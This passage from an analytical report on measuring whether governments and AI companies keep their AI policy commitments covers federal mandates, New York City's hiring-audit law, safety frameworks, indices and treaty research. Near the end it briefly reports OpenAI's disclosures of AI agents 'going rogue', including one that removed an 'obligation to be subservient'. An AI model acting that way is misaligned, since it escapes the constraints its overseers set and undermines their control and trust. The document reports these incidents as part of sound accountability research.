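Agencies were late with many of the duties they did perform. The White House's budget office issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months after the deadline, and a report on cloud computing for AI research was about as late.

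The count gives every requirement equal weight, so an instruction to consider AI a research priority counts as much as one to create a new category of federal job. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge this, and they published their findings line by line so readers can choose their own weights. They add that several of the missing items were important, including guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI.

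They also checked whether agencies with regulatory powers had published required plans setting out their authority over AI and any rules they intended to make. By November 2022, five of the 41 agencies that the researchers thought were covered had done so. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI, more than 32 relevant collections of information and four planned regulatory actions. The two departments would score the same in a count of published plans.

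A later study by Ho and others, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), checked 266 agencies' public records up to 20 October 2024 for three things that the 2023 order and the guidance under it called for: a chief AI officer, a compliance plan and a budget request. Eighty agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer, and 89 per cent of those officers already had another senior job, such as chief information officer. About two-thirds of agencies had not specifically requested money for AI in their 2025 budget proposals, though the study notes that budget uncertainty may have played a part. Those that did request money asked for $270,000 on average to run the officer's office. The Defense Department was the major outlier, proposing $435 million.

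The share of agencies that published plans rose from 12 per cent under the 2019 order to 86 per cent under the new guidance. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers 41 agencies, including 19 independent regulators, while the second covers only 35 large agencies and also counts written statements that an agency does not use AI. But the increase is too large for these differences to explain.

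Of 42 agencies that filed full plans, 25 reported developing internal guidance on generative AI, 14 said they were setting up safeguards and oversight, and 9 explained how the safeguards worked in practice. A code for "has guidance on generative AI" would count 25 agencies, nearly three times the number that explained how their safeguards worked.

The study appeared on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump revoked the order. The revocation didn't undo the appointments and plans the study describes, but it soon made the figures out of date.

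### Employers under New York City's law

Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search private employers' materials as job applicants would, looking for the published bias audit and the notice about the automated hiring tool that Local Law 144 requires employers to provide. The 391 employers were randomly sampled from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for low-wage work. In October and November 2023, each student spent up to 30 minutes on each assigned employer. The researchers then checked everything the students found.

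The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

The study doesn't show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing report breaks the law. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document. For example, an employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have posted the report where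 applicants are unlikely to find it.

They also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law didn't apply to them. Two sent audit reports that the search had missed, and one had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city in order to comply. That last employer would look like a violator in a count of published reports, although it had changed its practices because of the law.

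The published audits are probably not typical either. Each gives impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects or scores one group favourably by the rate for the most favoured group. US practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors who were interviewed said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Some said that clients had paid for audits and then decided not to publish them. The law doesn't forbid low ratios, but publishing one could help someone sue. A researcher who coded the reports would therefore learn mainly about tools that did well.

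Enforcement was weak. The law relies on complaints, and Wright's team knew of none when it published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported significant gaps in enforcement, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Comptroller's office called enforcement "ineffective" and found that 75 per cent of test calls were misrouted, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If callers can't reach the right office, a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are obeying the law.

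### A missing record and a missed duty

Both studies relied on public records, and what a missing record means depends on the duty. If an organisation had to publish something by a certain date, a missing document usually means it missed the duty, as long as the search was thorough and the duty applied to that organisation. But an agency can comply with a duty to consider or prioritise something without leaving any public trace, which is why 26 of the 45 federal requirements are in the "could not be verified" column. The share that agencies carried out could be anywhere from 27 per cent, if none of the 26 was done, to 84 per cent, if all were.

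Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the hiring law applies to, so it isn't possible to give even a range for compliance. If 20 of them used covered tools, the 18 reports would put compliance at 90 per cent, and if 200 did, at 9 per cent.

Outside evidence can help show whether a missing document means that an agency failed to comply. The trustworthy AI order required most federal agencies to publish an inventory of their uses of AI. Lawrence and colleagues found no inventory for 168 (76 per cent) of the 220 agencies that might be covered, but the order didn't say whether an agency without AI had to file an empty one. They therefore used an earlier report, based on a survey of 142 agencies and sub-agencies, to identify those that already used AI. Of 49 agencies with known uses, 23 (47 per cent) had published no inventory. This rate is lower, but it is much stronger evidence of non-compliance.

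The opposite error is also possible, because a published record can be incomplete. Customs and Border Protection had published six privacy assessments of its facial recognition system, yet the system wasn't in its parent department's inventory. The housing department declared that it had no relevant uses of AI, although the earlier report had found some.

Reporting can improve without any change in the use of AI. After the Stanford team released its findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published inventories or explanations. Congress also made reporting a legal duty, and 21 agencies submitted uses of AI in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The Social Security Administration listed five uses in 2022. Brookings counts 17 of the agency's later uses as support for services and benefits, or 52 per cent of the total, which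 implies about 33 uses. The agency may have adopted a lot more AI, or it may have started to report what it already had.

Auditors with a right to see internal records can settle cases that outsiders can't, but recent audits in New York suggest that governments often don't have good records. The Comptroller reported in 2025 that the state had no effective AI governance framework for its agencies. A 2026 audit found that the city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to the New York politics publication City & State (2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. The increased reporting is useful, but the agencies still decide what to report. An audit of a national strategy would face the same problem on a larger scale if it relied on ministries' accounts of their own progress.

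### Indices that reward having a strategy

Some international indices of governments' readiness for AI credit a country for publishing a national strategy. This is understandable, because researchers can easily check for one in almost every country. But a government can then raise its score by publishing a strategy, even if it funds nothing in it. Lawrence and colleagues similarly warn that their own tracker could become unreliable as a measure once agencies treat it as the goal.

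Whether a country even has a strategy can be a matter of judgement. In 2023 Lawrence's team wrote that the United States had no national AI strategy as such, only a set of documents that together gave strategic guidance. Azin and Zandhessami included the country in their sample of national strategies by combining two of those documents. In an index with a yes-or-no indicator, the US score would depend on which reading the coders followed, even though its policy was the same.

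The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) considers frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state actors separately, so a country's good framework can't mask a lack of follow-through. Its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, scheduled the second edition for July 2026. The announcement, in the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, stresses the gap between countries that write enforceable rules and those that rely mainly on strategies and voluntary frameworks.

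Financial Nigeria's report shows how much it matters to separate frameworks from their implementation. Responsible AI content in the frameworks of countries in the Global South rose to 88 per cent, but 78 per cent of those frameworks are non-binding. There was evidence that governments had implemented measures in 55 per cent of cases worldwide and 45 per cent in the Global South. Coding only the frameworks would have produced the 88 per cent figure but not the others.

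The 55 per cent figure is the share of measures with some evidence of implementation, which may be only partial. A small pilot project might count as evidence, while a programme that a ministry never described online might be missed. Some of the ten-point gap between the Global South and the world may therefore reflect differences in how much governments publish.

### Strategies as signals

Judging a strategy by how much of it a government completed assumes that the government wrote it as a plan. *Talking AI into Being* (2022), a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, instead treats a national AI strategy as a mixture of policy and storytelling. The four strategies tell much the same story, that AI is inevitable and disruptive and the country must act, but each describes a different national path. Governments also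 put money behind these stories, which helps bring about the future the stories describe.

On this view, a strategy can have effects before any programme starts. An investor may read it as a sign that the government will welcome AI companies, and a university may open a course because it expects demand. The US government has similarly said that the trustworthy AI order would "signal to the world" its commitment to AI based on democratic values. Checking whether the listed actions were completed would then not be enough to show whether the strategy succeeded.

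The idea that a strategy can serve as a signal is a useful correction to checklists, but it can excuse almost anything, because a government can always say that a neglected strategy was meant to inspire people. The claim is worth taking seriously when somebody can name the intended audience and show that it responded, for instance with investment that followed the announcement and wasn't already planned. Signals also depend on follow-through, since investors who see that a government didn't pay out the money promised in its first strategy have good reason to discount the second.

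The argument works best for broad ambitions, such as becoming a world leader in AI, which no agency could mark as complete. It is much weaker for specific legal duties. The AI in Government Act required the federal personnel office to estimate, by July 2022, how many AI workers each agency needed. When Lawrence's team checked that autumn, the office had not done so.

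## Checking companies against their own safety documents

Fifteen AI companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments with the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. By 2025 twelve companies had also published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Outsiders can compare these documents with what the companies did afterwards, as Lawrence's team did with federal agencies. But companies publish less about their work than agencies do, and outsiders can rarely make them publish more.

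### From a document to a score

Researchers start by splitting the document into single commitments, because one sentence can contain several. In one sentence of the White House text, companies commit "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing the risks of AI. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned that sentence into four yes-or-no questions. They left out the fifth item, presumably because it was too general to check.

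Splitting the commitments into questions also determines how much each commitment counts. Seven of the 30 questions are about public reporting and only two are about rewarding outsiders who report flaws. If the eight commitments count equally instead, the average company score falls from 53 to 49 per cent and Microsoft overtakes Google.

Next, researchers write down what would count as keeping each commitment, ideally before they look at the evidence. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point for empowering trust and safety teams only if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Many more companies would probably have earned it under a looser test, such as whether a team exists.

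Researchers need to date both the evidence of a company's conduct and the commitment they check it against, because commitments can change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, and removed the thresholds from the final framework in August. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, but someone who compared the model with the August text would have found no threshold to exceed. Whether a draft binds a company is debatable, so researchers should decide in advance whether to treat drafts as binding and record their decision.

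Two people then score each commitment separately before discussing it. The two raters on Wang's team agreed on 76 per cent of scores, compared with about half expected by chance. The researchers send the company its draft scores and ask for evidence they missed. In the New York hiring study, researchers found two more audit reports by asking employers. The company can supply documents, but the researchers decide the score and should flag any evidence that nobody else can inspect. Finally, they publish a source and a reason for every score.

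A yes-or-no mark is too crude to record whether a company has followed its safety framework. Many commitments in these frameworks are conditional, such as a promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. If no model has reached it, the company has neither kept nor broken the promise. Researchers need at least four marks: kept, broken, unverifiable and not applicable.

### When four commitments in ten can't be verified

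Suppose a company has made ten commitments. Researchers find that it kept five and broke one, and they can't verify the other four. If they count the four as failures, the company scores 5 out of 10, or 50 per cent. If they drop the four, it scores 5 out of 6, or 83 per cent. The true share lies between 50 per cent, if the company kept none of the four, and 90 per cent, if it kept them all. With *k* commitments kept and *u* unverifiable out of *n*, the range runs from

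*k* / *n* to (*k* + *u*) / *n*.

The 83 per cent figure is about right only if the company kept its unverifiable commitments as often as the others. That is doubtful, because companies choose what to publish and have more reason to document the commitments they kept. Some commitments are hard to verify for innocent reasons, though, such as when a full description of a company's security measures would help thieves.

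The treatment of unknowns can also reverse a ranking. Company B has kept six commitments and broken three, and one is unverifiable:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, broken, unverifiable | 5, 1, 4 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Score if unknowns count as failures | 50% | 60% |
| Score if unknowns are dropped | 83% | 67% |
| Possible true share | 50–90% | 60–70% |

The ranges overlap, so the evidence doesn't show which company kept more of its promises.

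Now suppose company A publishes records showing that it kept two of the four unverifiable commitments and broke the other two. It has kept seven of ten, so it scores 70 per cent by either method. That is up from 50 if unknowns count as failures, but down from 83 if they are dropped. Counting unknowns as failures therefore encourages companies to disclose, which is a good reason to use that method in a public ranking. But the score then measures documented compliance, and readers who want to know about actual compliance need the range of possible scores.

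### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the 30 questions. They used only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company got a 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked. It got a 0 if the documents fell short or the researchers found none, so the scores measure what companies disclosed about their conduct.

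The scores averaged 53 per cent, ranging from 13 for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, to 83 for OpenAI. They don't separate broken promises from undocumented ones, so they can't be used to calculate a range like the one above. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting.

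The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Forum members may take more care, or they may have more staff to document what they do.

The lowest-scoring commitment was protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The abstract gives the average score as 17 per cent, but the results section gives 23. The difference comes from Palantir. The text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero on this commitment, but the published grid gives it full marks on all three questions. Those marks also raise Palantir's total from 37 to 47 per cent. Readers can trace the discrepancy only because the team published every score.

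Companies scored highest on watermarking and related ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 per cent. Eight companies, half of the total, made no audio or image models, and all eight received full marks. Up to 32 of the 256 points in the study may therefore not reflect anything a company did. A company with 11 points out of 30, including four received this way, would drop from 37 to 27 per cent if the researchers had marked those questions as not applicable.

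Vague promises are also easier to keep. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit any constructive step, even where a company's other behaviour contradicted it. That rule is consistent, but it lets a company pass with a small programme. A stricter rater would have no definite standard to apply instead, because "protect children" doesn't specify one.

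### Grading the text of safety frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. The totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

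These scores compare the text of each framework with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company kept 18 per cent of its promises. A company that copied the best provisions from across the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent. As an example of what their method can't capture, the researchers mention that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

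Grading the text handles vague wording well, because a company earns less for "we may consider" than for "we will". It is less good at judging the substance of a commitment. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would not reach it before release.

Some companies may also find it easier than others to make ambitious promises. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent on external audit for promising a yearly check of its compliance, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent for roughly yearly reviews limited to procedure. Companies outside the leading five developers had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to do what they write. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's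 framework, which came third overall.

The choice of documents affects the ranking too. In one assessment, Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5 per cent and DeepMind 20. Anyone who cites either ranking as a list of "the safest companies" needs to say what the raters read.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines text, disclosure and conduct in one grade. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, and uses evidence up to 3 June. Institute staff compiled the evidence and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains in their field, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain,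 then averaged the six domain grades.

Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed.

| Domain | What the experts mostly graded | Anthropic | Alibaba Cloud |
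|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Disclosure about testing | C+ | F |
| Current harms | Conduct, through benchmark results and reported incidents | B- | C- |
| Safety frameworks | Text | B- | D- |
| Existential safety | Published strategies, research and controls | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure, whistleblowing policies and track record | B | D- |
| Information sharing | Disclosure, signed pledges and policy positions | B+ | D |

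Alibaba Cloud has published no safety framework and didn't answer the survey. It earned its best grade in the domain that depends most on tests run by outsiders. It beat Meta there, although Meta did at least as well in the other five domains. Alibaba Cloud's grades in the domains based on disclosure may therefore be too low. But safety benchmarks are weak evidence of how a company would handle a severe risk, and the missing framework is a real gap. The institute says Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulatory system works differently.

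Some indicators directly reward openness, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey. On these indicators, a company that explains its weak safeguards in detail can outscore one that has strong safeguards but says nothing about them. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice and that it can't verify companies' claims.

Experts can also interpret missing evidence in opposite ways. Some thought there was little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

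### Model cards and other people's guidelines

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared developers' documents with guidelines written by others. A model card is a published description of a model, usually covering its intended uses, training data, test results and limits. The researchers found 83 guidelines, randomly sampled 25 and added a self-assessment list from the European Commission. From these and three templates for documenting AI, they derived 43 requirements, such as explaining how the developers looked for bias in the training data.

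They then checked ten cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Five came from a list of cards that earlier studies had praised, and the other five described models popular on the site in early 2025. Together, the five praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five popular ones covered 11. All ten described the model's training or evaluation, but none covered explainability or user autonomy, and there was almost no information on fairness.

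This is good evidence that model cards leave out much of what AI ethicists ask for. It doesn't show that the developers ignored these matters, because the study scores disclosure in one kind of document, and all ten cards refer readers to further documentation. It also doesn't show that the developers broke promises, since the study gives no evidence that they had endorsed the guidelines.

The 25 "guidelines" also differ from the documents in most of the corpora described earlier, because the researchers searched scholarly databases and accepted only peer-reviewed publications. The 25 include the counting studies by Jobin's team and Hagendorff, and the analysis by Ryan and Stahl. Some of the requirements therefore come from researchers' summaries of guidelines rather than from the guidelines themselves. Other requirements fit some models badly. For example, one is to explain how users learn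 that they are interacting with an AI, but one of the ten cards describes a model that only converts text into numbers for other software to use.

### When the company rewrites the promise

Company A in the example above could improve its score by deleting the commitment it broke. It would then have kept five of nine commitments, or 56 per cent, and a rater who excluded the unverifiable ones would give it 100 per cent. Someone grading the document's text would probably lower its grade. Researchers should therefore score a company against the version in force when it acted, and list the deletions separately.

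Such rewriting is common. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive safety frameworks and found that 75 per cent of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. For eight of the pairs, the company had published a changelog or announcement, but these did not identify 64 per cent of the significant changes, including additions. The figure falls to 30 per cent if mentioning the general kind of change counts as identifying it. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced a threshold defined partly as doubling the pace of AI research relative to 2020–2024 with one that refers only to "historical rates". Its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

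The 64 per cent figure is fairly uncertain. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, although Anthropic is one of the companies studied. No second person coded the changes. The models and Zhu often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed much more on whether it had mentioned the change at all and whether the change weakened a commitment.

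Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues scored the older version at 34 per cent, and they praise the company for explaining its reasons at length. Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the same revision didn't clearly identify 58 of 86 significant changes. The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic explained the main decision without listing every commitment it affected.

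Weaker wording can also make a promise impossible to break. Google DeepMind once wrote that it "will" update a model's safety case (its argument that the model is safe enough) through further testing and revised threat models. It later changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary", which makes a violation much harder for an auditor to catch. California law now allows fines for violating one's own framework, which gives companies another reason to prefer the weaker wording.

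### What incident reports add

Outsiders seldom see companies' conduct directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. Incident reports are one of the few other sources of evidence about conduct.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents and began introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Forlini describes these as the first reports under a new disclosure framework (*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). Of these six, one involved the removal of an "obligation to be subservient". A month later the company disclosed four more, involving financial, medical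 and government data. Forlini writes that OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

Reading OpenAI's safety framework would not have revealed this. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework the second-highest total of the twelve, and 75 per cent for its system of tracking risks. Both scores may describe the text fairly, but a written plan for tracking risks doesn't show how long a company will take to notice a serious incident or tell the public about it. The AI Safety Index also missed these reports because it stopped collecting evidence in June, and it gave OpenAI one of the three best grades for risk assessment.

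Incident reports have the opposite bias to disclosure scores. Simply counting incidents would penalise OpenAI for publishing them and favour a competitor that had not reported its incidents or had never looked for them. Companies also decide how to rate the severity of their own incidents.

For each incident, a company could publish when it happened, when staff noticed it, when they told the people affected and when they told the public. These dates would be more useful than a total number of incidents. Researchers could compare them with what the company had promised about monitoring and reporting, and so check some commitments they would otherwise code as unverifiable. Auditors with access to internal records would still have to check whether the company had left any incidents out.

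## Testing whether a document changed practice

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework without changing anything it does, because it may have written down what it was already doing. Compliance means that conduct matches the text, while effect means that conduct differs from what it would have been without the text. Hathaway (2002) makes the same distinction for governments that join treaties in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*

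A document can also change a company's practice even if the company doesn't comply with it. Suppose a company that tests two in ten of its models for dangerous capabilities promises to test every model before release, and then tests seven in ten. It is breaking its promise, but if nothing else explains the increase, the promise led it to test half of its models that it would otherwise not have tested. A rival that already tested every model before publishing the same promise complies fully, but the promise didn't change its testing. The rival should score higher if the goal is to decide which company to trust, but the first company is more informative for deciding whether to ask more companies for frameworks.

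Researchers can observe compliance with a document if the records are good enough, but they can only estimate what would have happened without it.

### Constitutions and the rights they promise

Legal scholars faced this problem long before anyone counted AI principles. David Law and Mila Versteeg compared the rights that constitutions promise with the rights that governments respect. According to *The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023), Law and Versteeg coded 729 constitutions, adopted by 188 countries between 1946 and 2010, for 15 rights such as fair trials and freedom of religion. They also scored how well each government protected each right in practice, from 0 to 1. A country's result is the average of its practice scores for the rights it promised.

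Scoring countries by the share of promised rights they respect favors those that promise little. A country that promises ten rights and fully respects six scores 0.6, while one that promises two and respects both scores 1, even if it ignores the other 13 rights measured. Law acknowledges in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of “sham constitutions”* (2012) that countries that don't promise much "don't do too badly, regardless of how they actually behave". Uganda isn't among the 25 worst countries on this measure, although Law calls its record undeniably bad. Scores that compare companies with their own safety frameworks have the same weakness.

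For each of 14 constitutional rules, Gutmann and colleagues give a country 1 for a promise it keeps, 0 for one it breaks and 0.5 for a right it never promised. If the rules are weighted equally, a country that kept six of ten promises would score 8 out of 14, and so would a country that kept two of two. It is debatable whether they deserve the same score, but counting only the share of promises kept would rank the second country higher, even though it promised less.

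Gutmann and colleagues also object to the data behind the earlier scores. Law and Versteeg needed five sources to measure practice, and for the rights to health and education they relied on life expectancy and literacy. Life expectancy also depends on wealth and diet, so it is a crude measure of whether a government kept its promise.

Better data would still measure only compliance. A government may respect free speech because of its courts, newspapers or voters, and might have done so without a constitution. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg estimated effect by using countries' constitutional choices since 1946 to calculate how likely each country was to adopt a particular right. They then compared countries with similar probabilities, only some of which had adopted it. Of the six political rights they tested, only "organizational" ones were associated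 with better practice. They argue that such rights create organisations with the means and motive to defend them. A right to form trade unions, for instance, produces unions that will go to court over it.

If the same holds for AI, a clause that sets up an independent auditor should matter more than one that declares a commitment to safety. Nobody has shown this, but coders could record whether a document gives anyone the power and a reason to enforce it.

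*The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions* applied a similar method to bans on torture, using data corrected for biases in earlier measures, and found no evidence that the bans reduce torture. The share of constitutions that contain such a ban has risen steeply in three decades. Counting the bans alone would therefore suggest a growing consensus against torture, but would not show whether torture had declined.

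### Treaties and human rights records

Hathaway tested whether human rights treaties changed practice in 166 countries from 1960 to 1999, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and women's representation in politics. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better ratings than countries that hadn't, but richer, more peaceful and more democratic countries may behave better whether or not they ratify. Once Hathaway accounted for such factors, ratification was often associated with worse practice than expected, and no treaty was reliably associated with better practice. The exception was fully democratic countries, where ratification was associated with better records.

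Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying a treaty is also a public statement. Where monitoring is weak, a government earns credit for that statement whether or not it acts on it, and the credit can relieve the pressure for real change. Critics of voluntary AI principles suspect that companies benefit in the same way.

Hathaway lists two rival explanations for the result. Governments with bad records may be more inclined to ratify. Outsiders may also learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified, which makes those countries look worse than they are. The data also have faults. The ratings for torture and fair trials come from US State Department reports, which critics have accused of political bias, and the data on genocide use a different definition from the treaty's.

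*Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* describes further obstacles. Nearly every country has joined the major treaties, so few non-members remain for comparison. Countries took decades to join the early treaties, which gave researchers time to compare members with non-members, but most countries joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child within about five years. The standards for reporting abuses have also changed, so a government's rating can change even if its conduct does not. According to the essay, a study that deals with all these problems at once is close to impossible.

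Other researchers have reached different results. According to the essay, Beth Simmons found that ratification was associated with better practice for seven of 13 agreements. The improvement was in countries moving towards democracy, not in stable democracies, which is hard to reconcile with Hathaway's exception.

A much broader review covered treaties in six policy areas. Its lead author reports in Democracy Without Borders that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. Only trade and finance treaties were associated with measurable progress towards their aims, according to Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work*. That title overstates the finding, because obstacles to measurement could hide a modest effect, especially in human rights.

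Trade and finance may also be easier to monitor. Hathaway contrasts human rights treaties with an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions. Information about compliance with that rule is readily available, and Simmons found that the rule had a significant influence on governments. This is one reason to expect more from AI rules that force companies to produce records than from voluntary principles.

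### An experiment with a code of ethics

Companies choose whether to publish a framework, just as countries choose whether to ratify a treaty. An experiment removes this self-selection by randomly assigning who receives the document. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, had just revised for the first time since 1992.

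Researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code of ethics, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios, choosing between two actions or "unsure". One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in cars cut emissions only when it detected an inspection.

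The difference between participants who saw the code and those who didn't was not statistically significant in any of the 11 scenarios, among either students or professionals. The published counts imply that 43 per cent of the professionals who saw the code would have built the test-evading software, against 38 per cent of those who didn't.

The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the margin of error on that five-point difference is about 19 points either way. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference would take nearly 400 people in each group. McNamara and colleagues say that more participants might have produced significant results.

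The comparison was also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Both groups had read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a written code to that message and did not compare a code with no ethics message at all. Participants also only reported what they would do, without facing a real deadline or manager or risking their salary.

Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code of ethics was present and two that found no significant effect. Their own study adapted one of those two, Cleek and Leonard's test of business students.

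News stories may have more influence than codes. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have built the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. The researchers cautiously suggest that connecting decisions to notorious cases might help. But the experiment didn't randomly assign which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways, which is the selection problem the experiment was designed to avoid.

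According to *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties*, most experiments by human rights scholars survey Americans and find that information about treaty commitments has a modest effect on public opinion. Governments may respond to public opinion, so these experiments test one step by which a treaty could work, but they don't test whether governments respond.

An AI company could test whether a new pre-release checklist changes practice by giving it to a random half of its product teams and using its logs to compare how many teams in each half ran the tests on it. The teams would probably talk to one another, though, which would shrink the difference, and most companies have few teams working on their most capable models. Researchers can't randomly assign a national law, so they need other designs to study laws.

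### Following one decision

In process tracing, researchers use records and interviews to find out what caused a particular decision. If a company delays a model by three weeks after publishing a safety framework, the framework may have caused the delay, or the company may have been fixing a bug or waiting for computer chips. They look for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others, such as an email written before the delay that cites a threshold in the framework.

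The strength of such evidence can be put in numbers. Say that researchers begin by thinking it equally likely that the framework did or didn't cause the delay. They expect to find such an email in 40 per cent of cases where it did, and in 5 per cent of cases where it didn't. If they find one, the probability that the framework caused the delay becomes

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89.

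If they find no such email, the probability falls only to 0.39, because even a framework that worked would often leave none. Failing to find a document is therefore weak evidence against an effect, even when finding it can be strong evidence for one.

The method needs dated records, which companies rarely share. Dates matter because staff can cite a framework afterwards to justify a decision they made for commercial reasons. A company that offers researchers one delayed release to study will probably pick a flattering one, and a single case can't show how often the framework makes a difference.

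Chilton and Versteeg (2025) combined statistics with a case study to test whether adding more rights to a constitution has a downside. An experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile indicated that the public sees none. In comparisons across countries from 1946 to 2018, however, new constitutions with many rights were followed by worse protection in practice than those with fewer. A case study of how Russia adopted its 1993 constitution supported the same conclusion. The Russian case can suggest a mechanism that the cross-country data don't show, but it can't establish that the mechanism is common.

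### Fieldwork inside organisations

Researchers who interview staff or spend months watching them work can learn about decisions that leave no public record. McNamara and colleagues recount that engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating software but raised their concerns with managers rather than the authorities. A researcher with only the regulators' files would have found no sign of dissent.

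Interviews have already changed how researchers interpret the public record on AI. Auditors in New York City told interviewers about unpublished bias audits, which a search of employers' websites could not have found. These audits suggest that the city's hiring law led some employers to examine their tools even when they disclosed nothing, but they don't show whether the employers fixed the tools.

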